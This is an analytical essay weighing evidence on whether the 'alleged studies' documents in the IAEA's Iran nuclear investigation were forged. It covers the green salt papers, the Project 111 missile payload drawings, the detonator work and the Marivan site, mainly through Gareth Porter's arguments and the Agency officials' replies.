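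Iran had given the Agency some reason for this reading. In March, ElBaradei had summarised Iran's position as a claim that the studies either concerned only conventional weapons or were fabrications. Both answers could be honest if they applied to different documents, but Iran would then need to say which applied to which. Herman Nackaerts of the Agency's safeguards department later asked Iran to do this. The Agency also wanted access to people and records, and Iran did not grant all of it.

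Iran replied that an accuser should prove the charge, and that no state can prove its innocence when it is not allowed to keep the documents used to accuse it. This is a strong objection to treating Iran's silence as a confession, but a weaker reason for refusing interviews, because only Iran could let inspectors meet the people named in the documents.

### The green salt papers and Kimia Maadan

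Iran provided many records on Kimia Maadan, a company named in the documents, so outsiders can examine this part of the collection more closely than the rest. An undated one-page flowsheet has the company's name and the project number 5/13. It shows a laboratory-scale process for turning uranium dioxide into green salt, with an output of one ton a year. A second flowsheet shows a pilot plant with an output of 50 tons.

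Western governments suspected Kimia Maadan of being a front for the military. The Agency had wondered how a company with little experience could set up an ore-processing plant at the Gchine uranium mine so fast. In early 2008 Iran handed over contracts, budgets and project reports showing that the civilian atomic energy organisation had created the company in May 2000 to build that plant. Its core staff of about half a dozen had come from the organisation's ore-processing centre. The company made design mistakes, ran into financial difficulty and closed in May 2003. The Agency found this account consistent with what it already knew and no longer considered the mine an open question.

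The investigative journalist Gareth Porter thinks that these records expose the green salt papers as forgeries. He made the argument in an article carried by Common Dreams (2008) and at greater length in the journal *Middle East Policy*. There Porter also reports interviews with Olli Heinonen, who headed the safeguards department from 2005 to 2010. (The longer article calls green salt uranium hexafluoride, which is the gas that comes after it.)

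Porter's most precise argument concerns the project numbers. In February 2008 Heinonen showed Member States a diagram of the alleged programme. According to Militarist Monitor's *IAEA Official Pushed False Iran Intel*, another of Porter's articles, the diagram put the ore plant (project 5/15) and the green salt work under one military numbering system. But Iran's records, which the Agency accepted, show that the civilian organisation decided on a project with that number on 25 August 1999, while an internal Agency paper put the formal start of the warhead programme in early 2002. Porter concludes that a forger knew of the civilian number, invented 5/13 for the green salt work to match it, and did not expect Iran to be able to prove where the numbering came from.

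Heinonen replied that the Agency had information about other contracts held by Kimia Maadan, which it had left out of its reports. Porter notes that Heinonen did not dispute the date of the ore project. The reply explains how the company might have done military work, but not why the military's project had a civilian number. The military programme might have kept the numbering its contractor already used, though nobody has shown that it did. The gap of two and a half years also depends on the programme having started in 2002. The 2011 annex, published after Porter wrote, says that the work had come under the AMAD Plan by the late 1990s or early 2000s, so the programme may have been as old as the number. And a forger who knew the internal number of a civilian uranium project must have had some source inside Iran. The numbers are a good reason to doubt Heinonen's diagram, but they don't show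 who wrote the flowsheet.

Porter also argues that a company of ore specialists would not have received a contract for uranium conversion, which is a different kind of chemistry. But he reported in his earlier article that Iran had told the Agency before 2006 that Kimia Maadan helped the civilian organisation get round foreign trade restrictions by buying technology for the Esfahan conversion plant. Buying equipment for a plant doesn't qualify a company to design one, but the purchases support Heinonen's position because they mean that Kimia Maadan had business beyond the mine, some of it related to conversion.

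An American analyst quoted by the *Washington Post* in 2006 suggested that the military's second process was a fallback in case of an attack on Esfahan, or a home-grown alternative that Iran shelved when it proved inferior. Porter answers that Iran had committed itself to a different design years before. But the Esfahan plant was a declared facility, and a weapon programme using uranium outside the Agency's accounts would have needed to convert it somewhere else. This is a plausible motive for a second plant, but it doesn't explain why the designers would not have copied the civilian process, which engineers had spent years testing.

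### The letter with handwritten notes

The dispute over authenticity came to centre on a one-page letter. An engineering firm sent it to Kimia Maadan in May 2003 about a programmable logic controller, a computer that runs industrial machinery, which the company had ordered. The letter's text contains no reference to missiles, but the copy in the alleged studies documents has handwritten notes that refer to the leadership of the missile payload project. If the notes are authentic, they connect a real uranium company with the warhead work.

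Iran gave the Agency a copy of the same letter without any notes in January 2008. Soltanieh told Porter that an Agency team led by Nackaerts had also seen the original in Tehran that month and had accepted it as authentic. In his February briefing Heinonen described the two versions as identical apart from the handwriting. (The wording of the briefing comes from diplomats' notes, which the Agency did not review and which may contain inaccuracies, as Iran Nuclear Watch's *ISIS Publishes IAEA Nuclear Briefing Notes* (2008) points out.)

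Porter thinks that a forger obtained the letter, perhaps from the firm that sent it, and wrote the notes on it. Defenders of the document gave several explanations for the clean version. One was that the company might have made several copies for its staff. A senior Agency official told Porter that Iran might have "whited out" the notes, then suggested instead that there were two originals, one of which the sender had kept, and that the notes were on the second. Porter replied that the Agency could have asked the engineering firm, and he found no sign that it had.

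He finds it unlikely that Kimia Maadan made several copies, since the purchase was part of a secret effort to avoid American restrictions and a careful company would have numbered each copy. In the later article, he calls the letter a routine matter for the firm that sent it, with no particular need for security. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the first concerns the recipient and the second the sender. But if the letter was routine enough for an outsider to obtain, it was probably also routine enough to photocopy.

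The clean copy by itself is very weak evidence for or against forgery, because we would expect the Agency to find one in either case. An office that receives a letter may well have one copy with somebody's notes on it and another without, and a forger who wrote on a stolen letter would also leave a clean one behind.

The Agency nevertheless reported in August 2009 that the original letter demonstrated a direct link between the documentation and Iran. Porter rightly objects that the letter shows only that whoever assembled the collection had access to real Iranian correspondence. Someone who was not Iranian could still have written the notes, which are the only incriminating part.

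The handwriting could have answered that question. A US source told Porter that Washington refused to let Iran have a copy because Iranian security officials might recognise the handwriting and identify the writer. The concern was serious because the writer or somebody close to him could have faced arrest. But the refusal also meant that the people best able to identify the handwriting could not examine it, and the notes remained unverified.

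Heinonen told Member States about a further letter, in which the managers of the uranium project asked those of the missile project for a "technical opinion" on equipment for a green salt plant. Porter finds it absurd that anyone would ask missile engineers about uranium chemistry. He adds that Kimia Maadan closed within about three months of the last flowsheet, dated February 2003 according to a US intelligence source, which left hardly any time to go from a sketch to choosing equipment. The timing is the better objection, because managers in a shared programme send each other papers for all sorts of reasons, and "technical opinion" may have been a formality. Iran could not comment on either point in detail because the Agency had no copy of the linking documents to show it.

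### Why documents may have no stamps

Intelligence services often alter stolen documents before sharing them. An organisation can trace a leak by giving each recipient a slightly different copy, with a changed comma, a deliberate misspelling or a different mark in the margin. To prevent tracing, a service that has obtained a document may remove its stamps and registration numbers, retype it in a new format, or rewrite some of the sentences. Porter learned of the practice from an Australian specialist in computer investigations. He cites a 2009 example, in which a columnist admitted that a Persian document in *The Times* was a retyped version of the original.

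The same steps remove most of what an examiner would use to test a document. An examiner can compare a seal with other seals and check whether the typeface and filing number fit the office and the year. Retyping leaves only the text, so a genuine document looks much like a forgery that never had any marks.

Agency officials gave Porter two explanations for the missing marks. The senior official conceded that the marks were missing but called this "not a killer argument", because the suppliers could say they had removed them. He also said that the Agency did not know whether the original letters had been marked confidential. Heinonen suggested that a file copied straight from the computer on which it was typed would have no classification marks. This makes sense for drafts and test reports taken from one machine, but is less convincing for letters that offices had supposedly sent to each other.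 When Porter asked whether the Agency had requested the originals, Heinonen declined to answer.

Porter calls the missing marks prima facie evidence of fraud, but his own account of how intelligence services treat stolen papers undermines that claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of genuine documents and 95% of forged ones would reach the Agency without marks. The missing marks would then multiply the odds of forgery by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and an analyst who began at 50% would raise the probability of forgery to about 51%.

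Porter's criticism of the Agency is stronger. A supplier that had removed the marks could have let one or two Agency specialists look at the originals on its own premises, without revealing anything to Iran. Porter's interviews suggest that in 2009 the Agency had not yet asked even the basic question about the markings. According to the 2011 annex, it later asked about the supplier's forensic tests.

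### The comparison with the Niger letters

Porter sees a double standard when he contrasts this with the Agency's handling of the letters about Iraq buying uranium from Niger. In March 2003, the Agency exposed the letters as not authentic after comparing their form, format, contents and signatures with other correspondence. Five years later, it faulted Iran in its reports for concentrating on form and format at the expense of substance.

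The charge is partly fair. The documents' form had been decisive evidence in the Niger case, so the Agency had no good reason to treat Iran's remarks about form as an evasion. It could have told the Board that the alleged studies documents had no classification marks and explained why they might lack them. According to Porter, its reports never mentioned the marks.

The Niger letters, by contrast, had dates, signatures and official details that the Agency could check, and several were wrong. A signature in the name of someone who no longer held the post is very hard to explain in a genuine letter. If 20% of forged letters and only 1% of genuine ones had such a fault, an analyst who began with even odds would put the probability of forgery at about 95% after finding one. The alleged studies documents mostly lacked signs of official origin, so the Agency had no such details to prove wrong.

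The best equivalent in Iran's case is its claim that the letters did not follow the defence ministry's format. The Agency could have tested this by comparing them with undisputed ministry letters from the same years, if Iran had supplied those and the Agency had been able to see the originals of the disputed letters. Without those originals, an odd layout might have come only from someone retyping the text. The Niger case shows how useful such a comparison can be, but not that the Iranian papers would have failed one.

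### Whether the collection was too large to forge

The Agency and its supporters relied on the size and detail of the collection. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Excerpts from Internal IAEA Document on Alleged Iranian Nuclear Weaponization* (2009) cites an intelligence official who had examined the files and said that they contained extensive data from experiments, and that falsifying so much would be extremely difficult. The institute, a Washington research group, also reported that the nuclear and other experts it had questioned over several years consistently thought the information looked authentic.

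The file's length and detail are a reasonable argument against forgery. A forger would have to keep names, dates, measurements and project numbers consistent across a thousand pages, and each added page makes a mistake more likely. Test data are especially hard to invent because the figures have to obey physical laws and still show the small irregularities of real measurements. An intelligence service could hire people able to do this, but the work would take a long time, and a far smaller file might have been just as persuasive.

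A forger could, though, have added a few pages to a large body of genuine material on conventional explosives or missiles to give it a nuclear purpose. The volume of test data would then be no evidence that the added pages were genuine. In the green salt case, the important evidence is very short: a one-page flowsheet, some notes in the margin of a letter, and a few inter-project letters that Iran never saw. The argument from volume is strongest for the experimental data and weakest for these papers, on which the link between uranium and the missile largely depended.

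Critics found apparent slips, including the errors in the flowsheet and the project numbers. Porter also argues that the missile drawings show a warhead shape that Iran had already abandoned. A few faults in a thousand pages don't prove forgery, since real engineering archives also contain mistakes and obsolete drawings. But outsiders could not judge how common the faults were, because Iran saw only 86 pages and Porter worked from published descriptions of them.

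The choice of subjects puzzled even people who thought the files were genuine. David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Porter in 2008 that experts who had read the documents didn't know what to make of them. He asked why they covered only these three subjects and left out so many other parts of a weapon programme. The gaps don't clearly support either side, because a thief would probably reach only some of the real files, and a forger might leave out the subjects he knew least about.

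Agency officials disagreed about whether the documents were genuine. Two Israeli writers, Yossi Melman and Meir Javadanfar, conducted interviews at the Agency in 2005 and 2006 and found that some senior officials believed a Western intelligence service had fabricated the documents. Albright said in 2008 that ElBaradei's office considered them forgeries. ElBaradei himself told the Board only that the Agency was still trying to clarify whether they were authentic. Heinonen, who defended the information as credible, told Porter that he had never claimed the documents were genuine.

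### How the documents left Iran

A clear record of where the files came from could have made up for the missing marks. The United States obtained the files in 2004 and has never said publicly who brought them. Officials at first told the Agency and journalists that the files came from a laptop stolen from a participant in the programme whom German intelligence had been trying to recruit. A senior Agency official told Porter in 2009 that this version had since been "walked back".

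The Institute for Science and International Security then published a different account, which it attributed to intelligence officials with direct knowledge of the case. In this version, German intelligence had recruited an Iranian, who passed his records to his wife shortly before his arrest. She fled to Turkey and gave the electronic media to American authorities. The word "laptop" may have referred only to how the United States shares sensitive data. *Der Spiegel* added in 2010 that the man was a businessman with construction contracts at nuclear sites, and that Iranian intelligence had discovered him in 2003.

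Porter points out that four of the missile papers concern work completed in January and February 2004, which a spy caught in 2003 could not have collected. This conflicts with the magazine's version. The institute's account gives no date for the arrest. The conflict would disappear if the magazine had the date wrong or if a second source had supplied the later papers.

Other reports suggest that an Iranian opposition group supplied the documents. Karsten Voigt, a German foreign ministry official, said in 2004 that the information came from "an Iranian dissident group". Iran's ambassador to the UN, Mohammad Khazai, later accused an opposition group of giving Washington fabricated evidence, RFE/RL reported. Porter identifies the group as the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, an armed movement in exile, and argues that Israel made the documents and used the group to deliver them. He cites Israel's motive,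 its contacts with the group, and a Mossad unit that began briefing foreign journalists on Iran's nuclear work in 2003.

None of this is direct evidence that Israel forged anything. Porter's own comparison also weakens his case. In August 2002 the political arm of the same movement revealed the sites at Natanz and Arak. The information was correct, and several of his sources say it came from Israel. If the alleged studies documents came by the same route, a reader would have good reason to ask about the motives of the people who passed them on, but could not conclude that the documents were false.

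### The 2015 finding on green salt

When the IAEA closed the file in December 2015, it judged the green salt process technically flawed and of low quality. Iran had said in 2008 that the flowsheet contained mistakes, and Heinonen had conceded "technical inconsistencies" that February. Iran could therefore claim that the Agency had finally accepted its criticism. The flaws might also point to a forger with limited knowledge of uranium chemistry, since Iran's civilian engineers already did this work well.

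Supporters of the documents could take the same finding as a sign of poor Iranian work. One suggestion in the *Washington Post* in 2006 was that Iran dropped the process because it was worse than the one it already had. Porter's evidence that Kimia Maadan was an unlikely choice for the job also fits this reading. A handful of ore specialists with money troubles might well have produced a flawed flowsheet if they had tried to design a conversion plant.

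The Agency judged the green salt process to be poorly designed. The quality of the design could not show who drew the flowsheet, but the finding weakened one part of the case against Iran whoever drew it, because green salt was the project in the alleged studies documents that was supposed to handle uranium.

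## The missile payload studies and the workshops

The missile papers made up far more of the alleged studies documents than the green salt flowsheets did, and American officials relied on them most. Robert Joseph, a US under-secretary of state, presented the collection to the Agency's leaders in Vienna in July 2005. According to Porter, Joseph emphasized drawings of the Shahab-3's re-entry vehicle as evidence that Iran wanted to fit a nuclear weapon into it.

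### Project 111

The annex to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) describes the missile work, which the papers call Project 111 and date to 2002 and 2003. The project's purpose was to fit a new spherical payload into the missile's existing payload chamber, the container inside the re-entry vehicle.

According to the papers, engineers used commercially available software to model at least 14 successive designs of the chamber and its contents and calculate how each would withstand launch and flight. Workshops made prototype parts. The engineers also considered testing a prototype under simulated flight stresses and made limited preparations for assembling the parts. Six engineering groups wrote many technical reports, which make up a substantial part of the collection. The groups also worked on a firing system for the payload, which Iran dismissed as "an animation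 game".

None of this identifies the payload. In a November 2005 letter, reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Iran Dope Concerns RV Not Warhead* (2005), David Albright complained that *The New York Times* had described the files as plans for a nuclear warhead. He pointed out that the information did not contain the word "nuclear" and that the re-entry vehicle carried what he called a "black box". According to an earlier news report, the idea of an implosion warhead was inferred from the spherical shape and a set of bridge wires for setting off explosives.

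A division of labour might explain the silence. The Institute for Science and International Security (2009) published excerpts from an internal Agency draft. According to the draft, Project 111 was responsible for the inner cone of the re-entry vehicle and a control set for the explosives, while a separate Project 110 was to produce the contents of the sphere. Engineers who only had to make sure a heavy ball survived a missile flight would need to know its weight and dimensions, but not necessarily its purpose.

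The Agency studied the reports at length and found them consistent with one another and with other information it had. Member States had given it the masses and dimensions of components that Iran was allegedly developing, including simulated bomb parts made of tungsten, and these figures corresponded to those in the missile studies.

Some of the papers' contents became public very early. Heinonen told diplomats in February 2008 that several countries' intelligence agencies had supplied corroborating evidence, according to notes described in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran papers imply atomic subterfuge*. He reportedly also described a warhead that would burst about 600 yards above its target. Jeffrey Lewis, founder of the blog Arms Control Wonk (2008), attached an "echo chamber warning" to the claim of corroboration and noted that the press had reported the burst height in March 2005. Anyone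 who gave the Agency that detail later could have taken it from press reports.

### The payload table

The papers did not name the payload, so the Agency tried to work out what it could be. Its staff presented the result to Member States at the February 2008 briefing as a one-page table, which the annex reprints as Attachment 2.

The columns of the table are six possible payloads: a biological weapon, a chemical weapon, conventional high explosive, a device that produces an electromagnetic pulse (which can disable electronics), a satellite and a nuclear weapon. The rows are features that the analysts found in the documents:

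- the payload's mass and dimensions
- a box containing a high-voltage generator
- a burst in the air below 3,000 feet
- multiple detonators
- no means of releasing the chamber or its load, and no antennas
- a 400-metre shaft in a sketch of a test

The analysts rated each payload's fit with each feature as likely, possible, unlikely or impossible. In the last row, they rated each payload against the whole package.

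The IAEA did not explain the individual ratings in the annex, but much of the reasoning can be inferred. A satellite has to leave its capsule and communicate with the ground, so a closed chamber without an antenna would not suit one. A closed chamber would also prevent the release of chemical or biological agents. A conventional warhead can usefully burst in the air, but its designers probably wouldn't need a shaft 400 metres deep to test it. The IAEA concluded that it could rule out every non-nuclear payload that might be expected to have an airburst option. The Washington Times (2011) reported that the IAEA rated chemical, biological and conventional explosive warheads as unlikely in the chart.

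The shaft is the most doubtful item on the list. It belongs with the papers on testing explosives, so it is evidence about the missile's payload only if both sets of papers describe the same programme. In the internal draft, Agency staff called the payload "quite likely to be nuclear", but in the annex they allowed that the work "may be relevant" to a non-nuclear payload. Still, the features fit a nuclear warhead much better than any alternative, and experts from states that had not supplied the information took part in the assessment.

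At a meeting in Tehran in May 2008, Iranian officials agreed that the information, if true, would amount to a programme to develop a nuclear weapon. For the missile papers, this ruled out one of the two answers ElBaradei had heard from Iran that March, that the studies concerned only conventional weapons. Iran's remaining answer was that the papers were fabrications.

The Agency nevertheless kept asking about the payload's purpose. In August 2009 it pointed out that Iran had acknowledged working on the Shahab-3, and asked Iran to discuss the studies to rule out that they were for a nuclear payload. Porter shares Iran's objection about the burden of proof, which has some force here because a state that denies carrying out a study cannot also show that the study was innocent. Iran could have offered records of what its missile engineers were doing in 2002 and 2003, though few governments would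 willingly show those to foreigners.

The table could not show whether the drawings were forged, because all six columns rest on the assumption that somebody in Iran meant to build what was drawn. A forger who wanted to incriminate Iran would have drawn a sphere with many detonators and no way out of the chamber, and the analysts would have filled in the table the same way.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst is 60% sure that the papers are genuine, and 95% sure that they describe a nuclear payload if they are. The probability that they record real work on a nuclear payload is then

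0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57

or 57%. Better experts might raise the 95% to 99%, but this would bring the result only to about 59%. To get much further, the analyst needs evidence about where the papers came from.

Even if the studies of a nuclear payload were genuine, they would not show who had ordered them. Albright asked in 2005 whether a missile team had started the work on its own or whether Iran's political leaders had commissioned it as part of a larger effort. Gordon Oehler, who once ran the CIA's nonproliferation centre, said that a person with a good idea and good connections can get a missile programme approved even if there is no "master plan for a nuclear weapon".

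### The outdated nose cone

Porter's best argument for forgery is that the drawings show an old design of the missile's nose. They show the simple cone of the No Dong, the North Korean missile that Iran had bought in the 1990s and called the Shahab-3. The new missile that Iran tested on 11 August 2004 had a nose with a stepped outline like a baby's bottle. Heinonen confirmed to Porter that the drawings show the old shape, as Inter Press Service's *Iran Laptop Papers Showed the Wrong Missile Warhead* (2010) reports.

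The drawings date from March and April 2003. Michael Elleman, who led a study of Iran's missiles for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, told Porter that work on the new nose must have begun by 2002. The new missile, later named the Ghadr-1, could carry conventional explosives 1,500 to 1,600 kilometres, compared with 800 to 1,000 for the old one. The longer range put Israel within reach for the first time. Porter finds it implausible that Iran would design a nuclear payload for the missile it was about to replace.

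A forger, however, could easily have made this mistake. According to Elleman, nobody outside Iran knew about the new nose before the test. Iran had also announced in 2001 that the Shahab-3 was in serial production, and in July 2003 that it was operational. An outsider drawing Iran's main missile in 2003 would have drawn the old cone.

After the August 2004 test, the mistake would have been much harder to make. In 2005 Albright used photographs of the new nose to estimate that an Iranian warhead would have to be as small as about 600 millimetres in diameter. So any forger must have finished most of the drawings before the test. Arms Control Wonk quotes a press report that the United States obtained them in November 2004, three months after the test. Porter says that by then it was too late to produce a whole new set. That may be so, but a forger would still have chosen to hand over drawings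 that the test had made look wrong.

Heinonen gave Porter two explanations for the old cone. In one, he suggested that the group behind the drawings was working with Fakhrizadeh and "not working with the missile programme", so it might not have known about the new design. Porter replies that the collection includes a letter of 3 March 2003 from Fakhrizadeh to the Shahid Hemat Industrial Group, which worked on Iran's missiles, asking it to transfer data promptly. Heinonen later accepted that the group would have needed the missile's basic dimensions from the missile programme.

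The letter is less damaging to Heinonen than Porter thinks. A separate team would have had to write and ask for data that a team inside the missile programme already had. Shahid Hemat could have sent the requested Shahab-3 figures without mentioning a secret successor. It is still odd that nobody senior enough to know about both projects stepped in, since the payload would have been useless without a missile to carry it.

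Heinonen's other explanation was that the engineers received their orders before the missile programme decided to change the design, and then could not alter their work plan. Porter answers that development of the new missile had begun by 2000, while the Agency's internal draft dates the start of the warhead programme to early 2002. But Elleman estimated that the innovations, including the nose, dated from two to five years before the test, between August 1999 and August 2002. Heinonen's explanation fails if the early end of that range is right, but at the late end, the order to the payload team could have come a few months before the new nose.

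In early 2003 the Shahab-3 was the missile Iran had, and its successor had not flown, so engineers might well have started with the existing chamber and planned to adapt the payload later. Neither man raises this simpler possibility in these exchanges. There is some reason to doubt it, because the International Institute for Strategic Studies thinks it "very dubious" that Iran ever made the Shahab-3 in significant numbers.

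The old nose cone therefore makes forgery more likely, because a forger would very probably have drawn it, while a real Iranian team might have drawn either shape. But it is not the "fatal flaw" that Porter calls it. Albright's *In Response to Gareth Porter's Ridiculous Attack* says that he too was sympathetic to doubts about the papers until evidence from several countries persuaded him that the allegations were credible. It does not describe that evidence or answer the point about the nose cone.

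In 2018 Israel published a drawing that bears on this dispute, from an archive its agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. Inbar (2018), in *Within Striking Distance*, identifies it as a Project 111 design for the cone-shaped nose of the first Shahab-3. If the archive is genuine, Iranian engineers did work with the outdated shape, and Porter's argument fails. A reader who shares his suspicion that Israel forged the first set of documents will find the drawing less convincing, since anyone forging a second set would have made sure it matched the first.

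### The workshops

The missile papers also identified the workshops that had made the prototype parts, which gave inspectors something to check on the ground. By 2011 the Agency knew that the workshops existed, but Iran had refused to let inspectors visit them.

Iran relented under the Road-map, a July 2015 agreement with the Agency to settle the outstanding questions by the end of that year. On 30 September it showed the Agency a short video of each of three workshops. It said it had filmed two from the inside, and the third only from the outside because the business had closed. On 15 October Agency staff visited the two that were still operating. The Agency concluded that these were the workshops described in the documents, and that their features and capabilities were consistent with those descriptions.

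If the inspectors had found no workshops, or workshops without the machines to make such parts, the case for forgery would have become much stronger. Their findings show that whoever wrote the papers knew of real Iranian workshops and knew roughly what those workshops could do.

How much the visits help to authenticate the papers depends on how good a forger's sources in Iran would have been. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that the papers are genuine, and that genuine papers would pass the check 95% of the time. A forger without sources in Iran might pass it 10% of the time, in which case the visits would raise the probability that the papers are genuine to about 90%. A forger with good sources might pass it 70% of the time, and the probability would rise only to about 58%. The 58% figure is more relevant because the letter to Kimia Maadan had already shown that the people who assembled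 the collection had access to real Iranian correspondence.

The visits could not establish that anybody had made missile parts there. Twelve years had passed, and a workshop able to machine a mock-up payload chamber can also make parts for many other customers. The Agency did not publish the features it had compared, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were distinctive or common to hundreds of Iranian workshops. Its account also does not mention order books from 2002 and 2003 or interviews with people who worked there then, either of which might have connected the workshops with Project 111. The Agency wrote that it had received no other information on the missile work since 2011, and it did not say whether Iran had carried out the studies.

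## Detonators, the explosive initiation system and the foreign expert

Iran denied the missile studies outright but admitted some of the work on explosives. In 2008 it told the Agency that it had developed fast detonators. In 2015 it added that it had worked on multipoint initiation, which sets off an explosive charge in many places at once. The dispute over these two technologies was mainly about what Iran wanted them for.

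### Iran's reasons for making the detonators

Several of the alleged studies documents concern Iran's development of exploding bridgewire detonators, or EBWs, in 2002 and 2003. In the 2011 annex, the Agency described EBWs as a safe alternative to the detonators in a bomb design that the Khan network had supplied to Libya.

According to the IAEA, Iran said in 2008 that it had developed EBWs for civil and conventional military uses and could fire two or three of them within about a microsecond (a millionth of a second) of each other. Iran handed over a paper that two Iranian researchers had presented at a conference in Iran in 2005. The two published a similar paper at an international conference later that year. They worked at Malek Ashtar University, which Fakhrizadeh later headed, and at the Air Defence Industries Group of Tehran. Both papers indicated that Iran had suitable high-voltage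 equipment to fire the detonators.

This was good evidence that the detonators existed, because it came from Iran and not from an intelligence service. It also helped Iran argue that the work was not for a nuclear weapon, since engineers on a secret bomb project would not normally describe their work at an international conference. However, they might still have published the harmless part of it.

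Iran did not say in 2008 what it needed the detonators for. It supplied a short, undated specification in Farsi and a foreign document about a civilian use in which detonators fire simultaneously. The foreign document showed that this use existed, but not that anyone in Iran needed detonators for it.

Iran gave its reasons only in 2014, in what the Arms Control Association's *Iran Provides Detonator Details to IAEA* describes as the first technical exchange on possible weapon work since 2008. One reason it gave was that its Ministry of Defence had decided in December 2000 to make certain operations with conventional explosives safer. An industrial group connected to the ministry did some preliminary work, and further work from 2002 produced a successful detonator. Iran also showed the Agency a video of experiments, which it linked to its aerospace industry.

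In May 2014, Iran gave the IAEA a list of five accidents involving explosives to support its safety explanation. The IAEA found that they did not fit the timeframe and were unrelated to the detonator programme. In October 2015, Iran provided a table of six more accidents. Iran said all six involved explosives and fell within the relevant period, but the IAEA noted that at least one did not appear to involve a detonator. The IAEA did not say whether the other five supported Iran's explanation.

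An army that has had accidents has good reason to want safer detonators, but that doesn't explain why Iran also worked on firing several at almost the same instant, which doesn't make them safer to handle. Iran's dates are also hard to reconcile. In 2008 it said it had achieved EBW technology before the period 2002–2004, but in 2014 it said the successful work had started in 2002. Both statements could be true if Iran counted the preliminary work as an achievement. The Agency concluded in 2015 that Iran still had not explained the 2000–2003 activities attributed to it.

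Iran's other stated reason was that its oil and gas industry had identified a need around 2007 for EBWs in devices that sever pipe deep in a borehole. This explanation did account for simultaneous firing. Iran presented results from a limited number of tests in which detonators fired less than a microsecond apart. It said these tests were for a civilian application, according to the Agency's quarterly report, quoted in The New Daily's *Iran addresses nuclear bomb allegations* (2014). Iran said it had suspended the requirement in 2008 because of the Agency's interest in the detonators. Work on single detonators for the industry began in 2013.

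In Tehran in August 2014, Amano called the oil and gas work "not inconsistent with specialized industry practices" (IAEA, 2014). This meant that such a use was credible, but not that the Agency had confirmed the Iranian industry's request. Iran's note, *Communication Dated 19 September 2014 Received from the Permanent Mission of the* (Iran Watch, 2014), claimed much more, stating that Iran had proved the civilian purpose and that the issue was closed. A need that arose around 2007 cannot explain detonators developed in 2002 and 2003, so for those years Iran had only the safety explanation.

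### How common the detonators are

In 2011 the Agency recognised that EBWs had non-nuclear uses, "albeit few". By 2015 it acknowledged "a growing use" for civilian and conventional military purposes. Kelley replies in *IAEA: Most PMD Claims Groundless* that the market has grown steadily since the 1940s. He writes that companies have made millions of EBWs and that he knows of none that has gone into a nuclear weapon. Armies, mining companies and drilling companies use them routinely.

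The number of other users affects how suspicious the detonators are. Take five countries that secretly want a bomb and all develop EBWs (the figures are invented). If five other countries develop them for ordinary reasons, the share of developers that want a bomb is

5 / (5 + 5) = 50%

If there are 45 others, the share is

5 / (5 + 45) = 10%

The Agency therefore weakened its own inference when it replaced "few" with "growing", although it had learned nothing new about Iran. Kelley's figure of millions is not quite the right comparison, because most users buy their detonators rather than develop them. A better comparison would count the countries that were developing both EBWs and equipment for firing several together in about 2002, but neither Kelley nor the Agency gives that number.

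The long-distance firing tests that one Member State reported would have been better evidence of purpose. They would have shown whether the equipment could set off a device down a deep shaft, which an army would have little reason to check for an ordinary munition. Kelley calls the claim preposterous and says no electrical engineer would arrange a firing system that way. He also suggests that the Agency may have taken the idea from a 2015 *New York Times* article, but the claim was already in the 2011 annex. That mistake doesn't affect his engineering objection. The Agency received no further information on nuclear test preparations after 2011.

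### One state's account of the 2003 experiment

The Member State that reported Iran's alleged 2003 experiment with multipoint initiation of a hemispherical charge also described the measurements. It said that many optical fibres monitored the charge's inner surface and a high-speed camera recorded the light from the explosion.

The Agency's check covered only the existence and origin of the design concept. Nuclear-weapon states (under the NPT, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) told it that some known nuclear devices use this concept. This showed that the Member State had described a real weapon technology, but it gave no information about Iran. An amateur forger would have had difficulty producing such a description, but a government with weapon experts would not. According to Porter in Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim*, Albright thought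 the supplier was "probably Israel", which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons.

Two Member States told the Agency that, after 2003, Iran had experimented with a scaled-down version of the hemispherical system in connection with non-nuclear applications. If they were right, Iran was wrong to deny any hemispherical work, but it had at least one conventional reason for doing some. The Agency thought such experiments could still help to improve a weapon design. After 2011, Member States also gave the Agency information about small-scale experiments in the early 2000s and the safety standards at various test locations.

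Iran's account changed a great deal between 2008 and 2014. In its 117-page reply of May 2008, Iran said that it could not understand the subject and had done no such work. The Agency described its concerns in detail at a meeting in October 2014, and in November Iran offered some explanation of related scientific papers. The Agency's report that month, circulated as the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2014), states that none of this clarified the matter.

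In August and September 2015, Iran said it had needed multipoint initiation for a conventional military use since the mid-1990s and had begun to put the project into operation in 2007. It showed the Agency examples of a device called a ring wave generator, several of which it had filled with explosives and fired. The Agency thought Iran had apparently developed the device to improve conventional munitions. In its submission, Iran traced the concept to a design in information it had given the Agency in 2008.

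Iran had needed this technology since the mid-1990s, so it should have understood the question in 2008. Its denial of any activity is easier to defend, because it referred to the type of work described in the document, which involved a hemispherical arrangement. In 2015 Iran admitted working with flat and cylindrical arrangements but again denied using a hemisphere. The shape is important evidence of purpose because an implosion needs a spherical blast.

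The measurements in the two accounts also differ. Iran said it had tested the ring wave generator by trial, without a defined specification and with limited instruments. The Member State's account of 2003 describes an elaborate system for recording the explosion. Iran may have carried out two separate projects, or one of the accounts may be wrong. The samples Iran showed the Agency could confirm the project Iran described but could not rule out the other.

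### The change in the Marivan claim

In 2011 the Agency had placed the large experiments in "the region of Marivan". Marivan is a town in northwestern Iran near the Iraqi border, and SIPRI (2015) puts it some 500 kilometres from Parchin. In November 2014 Iran's ambassador offered the Agency a visit, which it declined. Another article by Porter, Truthout's *IAEA's Final Report on Iran Nuclear Program Defends Discredited Parchin Cylinder Claims*, says that the Agency gave no explanation. Kelley writes that it insisted other sites, including Parchin, had priority, and he suspects that it doubted the information.

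In December 2015 the Agency wrote that it had "reassessed" the location. The experiment had taken place at "a location called 'Marivan'" and not in the region of that name. The Agency didn't say where this other place was, what had caused the change, or whether the original mistake was its own or the Member State's. (Porter's article states that the 2015 final assessment mentions neither Marivan nor the foreign expert, but it mentions both.)

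The correction makes Iran's offer much less informative, because Iran could safely make it whether it had carried out the experiment somewhere else or had never carried it out. If the experiment took place elsewhere, inspectors would have found nothing in the border region, and Iran could have cited the visit as proof that the whole allegation was false. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) lists a place called Marivan among four sites where the Agency later investigated undeclared nuclear material.

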